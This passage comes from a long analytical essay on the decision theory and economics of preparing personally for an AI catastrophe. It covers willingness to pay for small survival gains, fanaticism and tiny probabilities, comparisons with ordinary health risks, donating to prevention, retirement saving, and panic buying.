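The comparison leaves out the futures in which the person would have survived without preparing. In those futures, they miss the money they spent. The baseline survival chance, *p*, is the probability of those futures, so the argument is nearly right when *p* is close to zero but fails when *p* is 0.9.

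The table uses the formula for willingness to pay to show how quickly the answer changes. It again assumes a person with lifetime resources of $2 million who would be indifferent between dying and living on $20,000. In every row, the preparation raises their chance of survival by 1 in 1,000.

| Baseline survival chance (*p*) | Most the person would pay | Share of lifetime resources |
|---|---|---|
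| 0.9 | $10,200 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | $18,300 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | $89,000 | 4.5% |
| 0.01 | $684,000 | 34% |
| 0.001 | $1,800,000 | 90% |
| 0 | $1,980,000 | 99% |

This is the dead-anyway effect again. Pratt and Zeckhauser accept that, in the extreme case, someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend virtually all their wealth on a small chance of a cure.

The size of the chance stops mattering only when death is otherwise certain (*p* = 0). The person would then pay $1.98 million for a survival chance of one in 1,000, one in a million or one in a billion. If they have a 1% chance of surviving without the preparation, they would pay only about $920 for an extra one-in-a-million chance, so even someone who is 99% sure of dying is still far from having to pay any price for any chance.

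### The revolver puzzle

Many people find the effect hard to believe, and a puzzle about Russian roulette shows why. In the puzzle, a person with no heirs has to play with a six-chamber revolver. According to an argument that *Zeckhauser's roulette* credits to Richard Zeckhauser and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the person should pay the same amount to remove both bullets if the revolver holds two as to remove one if it holds four. Removing both seems worth more, because it makes the person safe.

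The economist Steven Landsburg gives the steps in The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test* (2011):

1. Two bullets in six chambers are as dangerous as one bullet in three. Each gives a one-third chance of death, which the person can pay to eliminate, so the price should be the same.
2. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the captors will simply execute the person, and a 50% chance that they will make the person play with one bullet in three chambers. The payment makes no difference if they execute the person. It matters only if the game goes ahead, so the person should pay the same as before to remove the bullet.
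3. This arrangement has the same odds as four bullets in six chambers. The chance of death is two-thirds, and paying lowers it to one-half. The price should therefore be the same again.

In the logarithmic example, the person would pay 78% of their resources, or about $1.57 million, in both cases. Each payment multiplies the chance of survival by 1.5, raising it from two-thirds to certainty in one case and from one-third to one-half in the other. Because the formula depends on this ratio, a preparation that doubles someone's chance of survival is worth 90% of their resources whether it raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 50% to 100%.

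*Zeckhauser's roulette* questions this argument. With two bullets, a person who refused to pay and died would be a "dumb cheapskate" because paying would have made them safe, whereas with four, they might have died even if they had paid. A household might also hate the thought of dying for lack of a $30 mask. But that thought is unpleasant only while people are alive, and it would have to be extremely unpleasant to justify spending $1 million to avoid it. Wanting to avoid it also gives people more reason to pay for complete safety than for a small improvement in a bad situation, so it doesn't support spending everything on a small chance of survival.

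### Why fear of extinction doesn't help the argument

The table doesn't imply that people who are sure AI will kill everyone should spend nearly everything on preparation. Their belief puts their baseline survival chance, *p*, near zero, but it also lowers the survival gain, *d*, because supplies can't help in an extinction scenario.

Suppose someone thinks supplies would raise their chance of survival from 90% to 90.1% if extinction doesn't happen. If they rule out extinction, they would pay up to $10,200 for the supplies. If they come to believe extinction is 99% likely, their baseline chance of survival falls to 0.9%, and the gain from the supplies falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. They would pay a hundred times as much for each one-in-a-million chance of survival, but the supplies would provide only a hundredth as many, so they would still pay up to $10,200.

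As long as the person's expectations about the other futures stay the same, the two changes cancel exactly. Thinking extinction is more likely is therefore no reason to pay more. If extinction is certain, the supplies have no effect and the person should pay nothing for them.

The person who should pay a great deal is nearly sure of a disaster that would kill almost everyone who hasn't prepared but spare some who have. Suppose they think there is a 99% chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill 99% of unprepared people, and that a filtered shelter would save one in ten of those who would otherwise die from it. Ignoring other causes of death, the shelter raises their chance of survival from about 2% to about 12%, and they would pay up to $1.96 million for it.

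They still wouldn't have to spend everything. Ulrik Horn's shelter costs nearly $16,000 per person, including equipment and food, so they could buy a place in it and keep more than 99% of their money.

### What the money could do before death

People can't use money after they die, but someone who expects to die in ten years can use it until then. *On “prepping” personal households for AI doom scenarios* considers taking a sabbatical of one to five years, or saving less for retirement and spending more on experiences, as someone with terminal cancer might.

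This greatly reduces what the person should pay. Suppose that without a catastrophe they would live another 40 years, value each year equally, and spread their spending evenly over those years. A catastrophe is certain to kill them partway through unless their preparation saves them, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

| When the catastrophe comes | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|
| Immediately | $1,980,000 |
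| In one month | $1,550,000 |
| In one year | $317,000 |
| In ten years | $27,000 |

If the catastrophe is ten years away, paying to prepare leaves the person with less to spend during ten years they are sure to live through, in exchange for a small chance of 30 more. Someone who planned to spend most of their savings before the catastrophe would be willing to pay even less, because they would have little left to live on if they survived. The argument for spending everything is most convincing in stories about revolvers because the person in the story is about to die.

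Heirs have a similar effect. Suppose death is otherwise certain and immediate, but the person thinks that dying and leaving a sum to others is a fifth as good as living with it. They would pay about $36,000 for the 1 in 1,000 chance of survival, compared with $1.98 million if they had no heirs. If leaving the money is only a hundredth as good as living with it, they would pay about $679,000. As before, these figures assume that the heirs survive.

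In Pratt and Zeckhauser's own example, too, money has some value after its owner dies. By their formula, a person certain to die would pay 96% of their wealth for a one-in-four chance of survival, but 22% for a 1 in 100 chance and 2.5% for a 1 in 1,000 chance. So their remark about fatal disease applies to a "small" chance only if the patient cares very little about what happens to the money after death.

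Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, examine another assumption behind the usual explanation of the dead-anyway effect, that people can't buy annuities or life insurance. An annuity pays its owner for life, so someone likely to die soon could exchange their savings for a much larger income if they survived. Their money would then be worth more to them, and they would be less willing to give it up for a better chance of survival. This limits the effect for ordinary illnesses, but probably not for an AI catastrophe, because the company that sold the annuity might not be there to pay.

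### The best amount when death is otherwise certain

Even someone who faces immediate death and has no heirs usually shouldn't spend everything. Paying the full $1.98 million would leave them $20,000 to live on for the rest of their life, and at that level they don't care whether they live or die, so they would gain nothing by paying.

The best amount depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. With the earlier assumption that each $5,000 buys about 63% of the remaining gain, and a largest possible gain of 1 in 1,000, the results are:

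| Baseline survival chance (*p*) | Best amount to spend | Share of the possible gain it buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $3,600 | 51% |
| 0.5 | $6,500 | 73% |
| 0.1 | $14,500 | 94% |
| 0.01 | $25,500 | 99.4% |
| 0.001 | $34,000 | 99.9% |
| 0 | $37,500 | 99.9% |

As the baseline chance of survival falls from 0.9 to zero, the most the person would pay rises almost two hundredfold, but the best amount to spend rises only about tenfold. At $37,500, the person has bought nearly all the protection available. Another $5,000 would increase their chance of survival by about 0.035% of its current value, but would make their life as a survivor about 0.056% less good. If they spent $1.9 million, their chance of survival would hardly be any higher and they would have only $100,000 left to live on, so their expected utility would be about a third of what it is at $37,500.

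When *p* is zero, the best amount to spend is $37,500, however small the largest possible gain is. The person can gain only in futures where they survive, so halving every chance of survival halves the value of every option and leaves their ranking unchanged. A person in this position should take a 1 in a billion chance as seriously as a 1 in 10 chance, but in either case they should spend no more than about 2% of what they have.

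The best amount to spend depends on the assumption about returns. Assuming that the first $5,000 buys 63% of the possible gain might make the result too low for someone who needs a well-built shelter. If the first 63% cost $50,000, the best amount would be about $253,000. If it cost $500,000, the best amount would be about $1.06 million, or just over half of the person's resources. The returns might also diminish more slowly. If $5,000 bought half the possible gain, $15,000 bought three-quarters and $45,000 bought nine-tenths, the best amount would be about $199,000. In each case the person keeps a large sum, because surviving is worth more with money to live on.

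### When spending everything is right

Spending nearly everything can still be the best choice under three conditions:

- The person is otherwise certain to die, and soon enough that they have no better use for the money first.
- They have no one else to provide for.
- They can get the chance of survival only by paying nearly everything they own.

The last condition rules out buying a smaller amount of protection. Suppose a dying person with $2 million can buy a treatment that costs $1.9 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. They should accept, because otherwise they die with money they can't use, and the treatment gives them a small chance of living on $100,000, which they think is better than death. But if they already had a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovering without the treatment, they should refuse, because they would pay at most $1.8 million to double that chance.

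A household worried about AI is rarely in this position. It can buy respirators for tens of dollars and a year of food for about $1,200 per person, so it doesn't have to choose between a bunker and nothing. It also can't be certain that a catastrophe will come this month, or that everyone without a shelter will die.

The conditions are easier to meet for someone with very little money, because a purchase that costs a rich person 1% of their resources might cost a poor person nearly everything. If a poor person faced certain death next week without a $10,000 shelter, they would be right to borrow as much as they could to buy it.

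### Enormous prizes

In the examples so far, survival has been worth an ordinary human lifetime. Some people expect advanced AI to cure disease and ageing, so that anyone who lives through the dangerous years might live for an extremely long time. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* mentions living for ever. If present savings made little difference to the value of such a life, the argument for spending everything would be much stronger, even for someone who would probably survive anyway.

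Suppose survival means a million years of life and is worth 25,000 times as much as in the earlier examples, at every level of wealth. A person with $2 million and a baseline survival chance of 0.9 would then pay virtually all their money to raise that chance by 1 in 1,000. The best amount to spend also rises, but it depends heavily on the assumption about returns. It is about $54,000 if each $5,000 buys 63% of the remaining gain, and about $850,000 if returns diminish in the slower way. In both cases the person keeps more than half their money, though $850,000 is far more than a stock of tinned food would cost.

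Philosophers disagree more broadly about whether a prize of this size should count in full. Most people accept some long shots. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that is certain to save one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives on average, so anyone who maximises expected utility should choose it, even though it will probably save nobody. This reasoning becomes harder to accept when the probabilities are much smaller and the prizes much larger.

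*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem through the story of a robber who has forgotten his gun. The robber asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a reward the next day. Pascal refuses, so the robber claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The robber supposes that the 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, and offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

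The robber assures Pascal that the offer involves no infinite values, so Hájek's objection doesn't apply. His argument requires only that Pascal value every extra day as much as the last, without limit. If Pascal could gain at most 40 years, or about 14,600 days, he should refuse any such offer that is less than 1 in 14,600 likely to be honest. A shelter seller who promised a million years of life would have a much stronger case than one who promised to get the buyer through a bad winter, even if the buyer found the first promise far less believable.

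In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton argues for treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He says that people who always maximise expected utility can end up, with high probability, needlessly "poor and on death's door". Someone who gave all their money to Bostrom's robber would be in that position. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* defends a similar practice by appealing to the limits of what people can know. A household has no good way to tell whether its chance of dying from an unprecedented weapon is one in a million or one in a billion, so it has very little basis for a decision that depends on the difference.

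Ignoring small probabilities has its own problem, because whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on how risks are grouped. Suppose a household ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a pandemic kills someone in the household is above that threshold, but the household could divide it into 20 possible diseases, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000, and ignore them all. Yet the same mask would protect against all of them. People who use a threshold need a rule for grouping risks, and philosophers disagree about whether any rule works.

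*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than any certain but modest benefit. Wilkinson's example is a choice between saving one life for certain and funding speculative research with a tiny probability of bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong, but argues that the conclusion is hard to avoid.

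One of his arguments uses a series of trades, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* illustrates with numbers. A person starts with a guaranteed prize. Each trade lowers the probability of getting the prize by one in ten million but makes the prize much larger, so each looks like an improvement. After 9,999,999 trades, the person has a one-in-ten-million chance of an enormous prize. If every trade was an improvement, and a series of improvements always leaves a person better off, they should prefer this chance to the guaranteed prize. Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of those two claims.

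Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a similar story about survival. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9% chance of working. Then he offers one worth 100 years, with a slightly lower chance, and so on. After the person accepts 50,000 swaps, the ticket promises an unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and the person dies that night.

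Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It may be *reckless*, and recommend giving up any sure benefit for a tiny enough chance of a large enough one.
- It may be *timid*, and allow someone to refuse a tiny increase in risk however much they would gain by accepting it.
- It may be *non-transitive*, so that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

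The dying person would have done well to be timid at some point and refuse an exchange. But that means refusing to give up a thousandth of their chance of living for, say, 10,000 years in return for a life ten times as long. It is hard to say which exchange they should refuse first.

Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks people can refuse to be fanatical without much embarrassment. He argues that some arguments for fanaticism trouble only the less plausible moderate views, and that others also cause difficulties for fanatics. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes the intermediate view that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. He is mostly concerned with moral decisions that affect many people, but a household could draw the modest conclusion that declining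 to bet everything on a very long life doesn't by itself make it irrational.

The dispute over fanaticism matters less for preparations such as masks and food. A survival gain of 1 or 2 in 10,000 is comparable to risks that people already take seriously when they drive or buy insurance, so a household can pay for it without being fanatical. A household needs a view about fanaticism only if it wants to spend a fortune on a much smaller chance because the possible reward is so large.

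Even a household that accepted fanaticism would have to compare a shelter with every other long shot at the same reward, and choose whichever offered the largest chance for the money. If the reward is a million years of life, a small contribution to medical research or to preventing the catastrophe might offer a better chance than a shelter.

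## What else the money could do

Suppose a household has $5,000 left after paying its bills. It could spend the money on supplies, but it could also pay for medical care, give to an organisation that works to prevent an AI catastrophe, take a holiday or save for retirement. Buying supplies can be a mistake even when they are worth their price, if the same money would do more elsewhere.

### Ordinary ways to die

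Someone who cares only about staying alive should spend each dollar where it adds most to their chance of survival, whether the danger is a car crash or an engineered pandemic. The table shows average risks for Americans in 2023, in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death).

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | About 680,000 | 2,000 micromorts |
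| Falls | About 47,000 | 140 micromorts |
| Road crashes | About 41,000 | 120 micromorts |

These figures vary greatly with age. A 30-year-old has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying of heart disease in a year. Most people who died in falls were 65 or older, and the average risk of dying from one at those ages is about 700 micromorts a year.

Some cheap measures reduce these risks substantially. According to the US road safety agency, a seat belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front of a car by about 45%. Trials of blood-pressure drugs suggest that lowering the upper reading by 10 points reduces deaths from all causes by about 13%. Exercise programmes that train balance reduce falls among older people by about 23%, although the trials were too small to show how many deaths that prevents.

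The next table compares these measures over ten years with two preparations from the earlier examples, a $40 respirator and a $300 supply of food for three months. It assumes that treatment for high blood pressure and a balance class each cost $200 a year, and that deaths from falls drop by the same percentage as falls.

| Measure | Who it helps | Cost | Survival gain | Cost per micromort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
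| Seat belt | A driver with average road risk who never wears one | Nothing | 540 micromorts | Nothing |
| Blood-pressure treatment | A 60-year-old with high blood pressure and a 10% chance of dying within ten years | $2,000 | 13,000 micromorts | $0.15 |
| Balance class | A person over 65 with average risk | $2,000 | 1,600 micromorts | $1.25 |
| Respirator and food | The person in the earlier example | $340 | 200 micromorts | $1.70 |
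| Filtered shelter | The same person | $16,000 | 10 micromorts | $1,600 |

The 60-year-old should see a doctor before buying a respirator, and certainly before buying a shelter. But at $10 per micromort, the respirator and food are also a bargain, and $5,000 covers them as well as the treatment and the class. The household has to choose only when it considers something as expensive as the shelter.

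A healthy 30-year-old who already wears a seat belt has fewer cheap measures left, so a mask may be a sensible next purchase. The ranking also depends on a guess about how likely a severe pandemic is. If one were ten times as likely as the example assumes, the respirator and food would cost 17 cents per micromort, about the same as the blood-pressure treatment. Doctors have tested the drugs in large trials, though, while the figure for the respirator and food comes from an invented example.

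Accidents, suicide and homicide account for about 58% of the risk of death for Americans aged 15 to 44, according to John Clark Levin, who studies the path to superhuman AI. His advice to young people who expect advanced AI is to avoid motorcycles, heavy drinking and driving while tired, and to look after their mental health. If AI leads to medicine that greatly extends life, someone who dies at 35 could lose far more than the usual 45 years or so. Someone who buys a shelter in the hope of living for a million years therefore has an equally strong reason to drive carefully.

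### Prevention and the free-rider problem

Nobody knows how much a donation to prevention reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose $1 billion would reduce the risk by 1 in 1,000, and every dollar contributed equally. A gift of $5,000 would then reduce it by 5 in a billion.

To the giver, that reduction is worth about 5 cents, at the usual $10 million per statistical life. But it applies to all of the world's 8.3 billion people, so the gift saves about 41 lives on average, at about $120 each. (It would almost certainly make no difference, but it has a tiny chance of saving everyone.)

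Preparation is far better than prevention for the buyer's own survival. The gift reduces the giver's risk of death by 0.005 micromorts, while the respirator and food reduce the buyer's by 200 micromorts for $340. Even the filtered shelter, a terrible purchase by these figures, reduces the buyer's risk about 600 times as much per dollar as the gift reduces the giver's.

Someone who cares about other people may reach the opposite conclusion. On these assumptions, the gift is worth its price to anyone who values a stranger's survival at more than about 1/83,000 of their own, as almost everyone probably does. Other gifts may still do more good. Charities that prevent malaria can save a life for roughly $5,000, and preventing an AI catastrophe would save more lives per dollar only if $1 billion reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 40,000.

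Money spent on preventing an AI catastrophe might save fewer lives than money given to a malaria charity. In the main case of Charles Jones's model, spending a year's US GDP on prevention reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Counting everyone in the world, that is about $1.4 million per life saved. At that rate, $5,000 would save 0.004 lives on average, while a malaria charity would save one life with the same money. The first billion dollars should save more lives per dollar than this average, because people can fund the best projects first. But nobody knows how many more, so the $120 figure is an illustration of the calculation, not an estimate of what donors can expect.

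Self-interest leads people to spend too little on prevention even when everyone would benefit. Suppose 200,000 people each give $5,000, $1 billion in total. Each giver's chance of dying falls by 1 in 1,000, which is worth $10,000 to them, twice what they paid. But any one of them could keep their $5,000 and lose only 5 cents' worth of protection. If they all reason this way, nobody gives and they all lose the $10,000 benefit. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it is a standard argument for paying for such things through taxes or a binding agreement.

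### When prevention is also the selfish choice

Some people who think supplies are useless, such as the critic of the "AGI doomsday" guide, *Apocalypse prepping*, would put all their effort into prevention. This makes sense for someone who wants to save humanity, but self-interest alone doesn't justify it. If supplies don't improve the critic's chance of survival, a $5,000 gift to prevention helps more, but it is worth only 5 cents to the giver. A purely selfish person with these beliefs should do neither and spend the money on enjoying life.

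Prevention can be a good selfish choice for people with unusual influence. To match the 200 micromorts from the respirator and food, a person would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 2 in 10,000. At the assumed rate, that means directing $200 million to good uses. A senior official, the head of an AI company or someone who distributes large grants might be able to do that. Suppose an official could spend a week trying to persuade a government to put $1 billion into prevention, with a 1 in 10 chance of success. That would reduce the official's own risk by 100 micromorts, worth about $1,000, which might justify the week even for someone who cared about nobody else.

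Most people who work on the problem have much less influence than that. A researcher whose career reduced the risk by 1 in 100,000 would save 83,000 lives on average but gain only about $100 worth of personal safety. The career could still be an excellent choice, but the researcher would have to do it mostly for other people.

Work meant to prevent a catastrophe can also make one more likely. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that people who enter the field to make AI safer usually end up working mainly on making it more capable. Someone who expects to reduce the risk through their own work should allow for the chance that they will increase it.

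Many people care about both themselves and others, and can split their money accordingly. Henry, the pseudonymous researcher in Business Insider's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would threaten humanity's existence within a few years. He worked at a safety laboratory and gave a third of his income to AI safety organisations, and was also planning a shelter for himself and his family. He could reasonably want both, even though his donations did almost nothing for his own survival and the shelter would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

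*When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on preparation, then returning to prevention. One reason to divide the money this way is that extra supplies quickly become less useful, whereas one household's donations are too small to fully fund the good prevention projects, so the last pound it donates does about as much as the first.

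*Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* argues that people who pay to prepare give others a credible signal that they take the threat seriously. If that persuaded a few influential people to act, it could matter more than the supplies themselves, but there is no evidence that storing tinned food has this effect.

### The case for spending sooner

Fear of an AI catastrophe can also be a reason to enjoy the money now. Levin argues for this in a list of practical advice for people who expect AGI within a decade. He puts the chance that AGI arrives before 2030 at more than 50%, and thinks the future will then probably go either very well or very badly. If it goes well, most people will be much richer, so a family trip to Italy will add less to their lives in 2040 than it would today. If it goes badly, they may be dead. He therefore advises taking the trip now.

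Levin thinks people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than after 2050. He doesn't recommend taking on large debts, and he would still keep some emergency savings. If a household can't do both, he would generally choose time with elderly relatives over the trip, because the relatives might not live long enough to benefit from better medicine.

One reader objected that money invested before AI transforms the economy might grow a thousandfold and buy things that don't exist yet. Levin thought such returns were possible but unlikely to change what an ordinary saver could have, because governments might limit what the rich can buy and savers would be competing with people who already own billions. He doubted that cancelling one trip to have $107,500 invested instead of $100,000 would make a noticeable difference.

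High returns are a weaker reason to save than they seem. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing, as in the earlier examples, 7.5% more savings adds the same wellbeing whether the market then doubles or rises a thousandfold. This holds for someone who lives entirely on their savings, but the extra savings matter less if a rich society supports everyone.

Another reader raised the harder problem that AI might make human labour almost worthless before governments arrange any other income. Even modest investments would then help people survive longer. This reader thought the danger was greater outside the United States, in countries with no large AI companies to tax.

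### The comparison with a terminal diagnosis

A user of LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk, made the comparison with terminal cancer. The user was on course to retire early in a little over ten years and put the chance of a sudden, catastrophic rise in AI's abilities within the next few decades at more than 5%. After a cancer diagnosis, the user would quit work at once, spend as much time as possible with family and friends, and perhaps sell the house. The user reasoned that it might therefore make sense to do some of this already.

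The user also saw that several of these changes would be hard to undo. Someone with terminal cancer is nearly certain to die soon, but someone with a 5% risk will probably still need the job and the house.

*Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* quotes Matthew Gray, a board member of an organisation that supports work on existential risk, who has multiple sclerosis. He counts ageing, the disease and AI as terminal conditions, and doesn't worry much about the later stages of the disease because he is fairly sure AI will kill him first. Ozy objected that someone who expects another 47 years would be upset to learn they had only five. The people Ozy interviewed replied that those 47 years were never certain, because a car crash, cancer or a nuclear war could always have killed that person sooner.

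That may help people live with the fear, but a decision about money depends on the probabilities. If Ozy had a 10% chance of dying in five years and would otherwise live another 47, their average remaining lifespan would be about 43 years. With a 50% chance it would be 26, and major changes would be much easier to justify. One of Ozy's readers said that if they knew they had only a few years left, they would concentrate on their own projects and stop worrying about finding paid work. Since they didn't know, they still had to look for a job.

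### People who have stopped saving

Some people in the field have stopped saving for retirement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, stopped in about 2020, when he was 28, and told Price that he planned to have less money each year. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, also stopped, because he found it hard to imagine leaving money in an account until he was 60, when the world would be so different. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* describes a 2022 conversation with a researcher who said that none of his colleagues paid more than the minimum into their pensions.

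Others have moved some of their spending forward. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), Sharon Korinek, who describes herself as usually frugal, says she and her husband are taking an extra, very expensive holiday. Her husband, Anton, is an economist who studies AI.

These individual stories don't show how common the choice is. Kokotajlo also has a substantial sum, much of it from company shares, so he can spend for years before running short. A 30-year-old with little savings would take a much bigger risk by copying him. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who is sceptical of grand predictions about AI, told Price that uncertainty about the technology had led him to save more.

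Elon Musk gives the same advice as the pessimists, but for the opposite reason. According to Fortune, he said in January 2026 that saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years was pointless because AI and robots would end scarcity. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, available on ArcaMax, the economics columnist Allison Schrager (2026) describes a future in which AI disappoints investors, the market falls and doesn't recover for years, and the government struggles to pay for its commitments. People would then clearly need savings. She accepts that savings would be useless if AI killed everyone, but thinks this possibility shouldn't determine anyone's retirement plan.

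### What happens if the catastrophe doesn't come

Suppose a person has $1.2 million to live on for the next 40 years, the last 20 of them in retirement, and that an AI catastrophe will either kill them after 20 years or never happen. Ignoring interest, they could spend $30,000 a year throughout, or $54,000 a year for the first 20 years and $6,000 a year in retirement.

| Outcome | Spend evenly | Spend early |
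|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe after 20 years | $30,000 a year until death | $54,000 a year until death |
| No catastrophe | $30,000 a year for 40 years | $54,000 a year for 20 years, then $6,000 a year |

If the catastrophe comes, spending early gives the person 80% more to live on each year before they die. If it doesn't, they spend 20 years of old age living on a fifth of what they could have had, probably when it is too late to earn more. If each doubling of spending adds the same amount of wellbeing, spending early is the better choice only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 63%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, and at 20% spending early would be the worse choice.

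A smaller change makes more sense. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a simple rule for people who expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly. They should estimate the chance that it will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. The post's initial calculations support saving somewhat more than this.

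The example gives a similar result. The next table shows how much of the $1.2 million the person should keep for retirement, depending on how likely the savings are to be useless, either because the person has died or because everyone has become rich.

| Chance that savings will be useless | Best amount to keep | Amount under the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 10% | $568,000 | $540,000 |
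| 20% | $533,000 | $480,000 |
| 50% | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| 90% | $109,000 | $60,000 |

At 20%, the person should move about $67,000 from retirement to the next 20 years. That would pay for eight or nine $7,500 trips, so they could follow Levin's advice about Italy and still save nearly 90% of the usual amount. Even at 50%, they should save two-thirds of the usual amount. Saving nothing makes sense only for someone who is almost certain the money will be useless, or who already has enough.

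Even if AGI is likely to arrive soon, savings could still be useful, because people might survive it, lose their jobs and have to pay their own rent. *Rational retirement plans* proposes planning only for the next 20 years, on the grounds that money will buy almost nothing extra after that. If that prediction is wrong, a person who followed the advice would be old with little to live on, like the early spender in the example.

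The post on retirement saving suggests donating money that would have gone into savings, instead of spending it all on experiences. It argues that if AI turns out well, those experiences will become cheaper, whereas the chance to prevent a catastrophe may have passed. Levin reaches the opposite conclusion about the trip, arguing that it will add less to life once everyone is rich. If the trip would be just as enjoyable later, a person has reason to wait, but someone who might die first, or whose parents might, has a reason to go now.

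### Savings as general protection

Savings help in many more futures than any single piece of equipment. They can pay for food after a job loss, for medical care or for a move to a safer place. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) argues for building up substantial savings because he expects wages to collapse when AI can do most work. People might also retire sooner than they intend. The Center for Retirement Research's *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* (2026) examines this danger by following American workers aged 55 and over for a year.

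Leaving work voluntarily carries a similar risk. Kevin Estes, a financial adviser in Seattle, tells technology workers considering retirement that they may not be able to return (Fortune, 2026). A long holiday or an agreed sabbatical is therefore safer than quitting for someone who wants to live as if time were short.

Mowshowitz thinks AI may well destroy everything people value, but he still advises most people to save nearly as much as they otherwise would. He reasons that the future might turn out to be ordinary, and that money could be extremely useful in some strange futures. He also thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a few weeks or months, then feels empty. As a warning, he mentions the story that RAND's nuclear strategists didn't pay into their retirement accounts during the Cold War because they didn't expect to live long enough to use them.

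Retirement accounts are also easier to withdraw from than many people assume. In the United States, the usual penalty for taking money out early is 10%, plus any tax due. Mowshowitz points out that after some years the tax advantages are worth more than the penalty. A commenter on the pension post adds that some accounts let people take out their own contributions without tax, and that American law protects retirement savings from many creditors.

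Borrowing heavily on the assumption that the world will end is a much worse idea. A loan due in 2033 gives the borrower extra money only if they don't have to repay it. If they are still alive in 2033, they may be in serious trouble just when they most need cash. Mowshowitz makes an exception for mortgages.

Savings can't replace every kind of preparation, because they are useless when there is nothing to buy. During a long blackout, card payments may fail and shops may run out of water within a day. Masks may sell out by the second week of a pandemic. A household that spent $340 of its $5,000 on a respirator and three months of food would be ready for those problems and still have $4,660 for everything else.

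## How one person's preparation affects everyone else

A household that saves money instead of stocking up on food will have to shop when trouble starts, along with everyone else, and its purchases will leave less for others. If it had bought the same food a year earlier, the shop would have ordered more.

### Buying in a shortage

Suppose two households, A and B, share a shop that has 20 meals left, and nobody knows when the next delivery will come. If both buy as usual or both rush to the shop, each gets 10 meals. If only one rushes, it gets 16 and the other gets 4. A household that rushes loses the equivalent of 4 meals to queuing, higher prices and wasted food. The table shows what each household ends up with, in meals.

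| | B buys as usual | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A buys as usual | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| A rushes | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

A does better by rushing, whatever B does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if B buys as usual, and 6 instead of 4 if B rushes. B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 6 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had bought as usual. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

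The table assumes that a household values its sixteenth meal as much as its first. If it values each meal beyond the tenth only half as much, rushing alone is worth 9 to it, less than the 10 it would get by buying as usual. It should then rush only if it thinks the chance of the other household rushing is more than one in three. In this version, a rumour can start a rush that empties the shop, but a believable reassurance can stop it. Reassurance wouldn't help in the original version, because each household gains by rushing even if it is sure the other won't.

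Buying in calm times changes the outcome for both A and B. Suppose A bought 10 extra meals in the spring, when the shop could replace them, and storing them cost the equivalent of 1 meal. During the shortage, A can stay at home with the equivalent of 9 meals after storage costs, whatever B does, and B has the shop's 20 meals to itself. In a pandemic, a household that can live on its stores is also less likely to catch the disease and pass it on.

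These benefits disappear if A has a full cupboard and joins the rush anyway. They also depend on how fast people buy. A household that builds up 12 weeks of food over two years raises its purchases by about 12%, which shops can plan for. If it buys the same amount in four weeks, its purchases quadruple. The Americans who stocked up on water-disinfecting tablets in the autumn of 2026 were closer to a rush than to calm preparation, though the sales figures don't show that anyone went without them.

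### What happened in the shops in 2020

The best evidence on panic buying comes from British households that scan the barcode of everything they bring home. *Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) uses data on 17,093 of these households from January 2019 to August 2020 to compare each household's purchases before the first COVID-19 lockdown with its purchases a year earlier.

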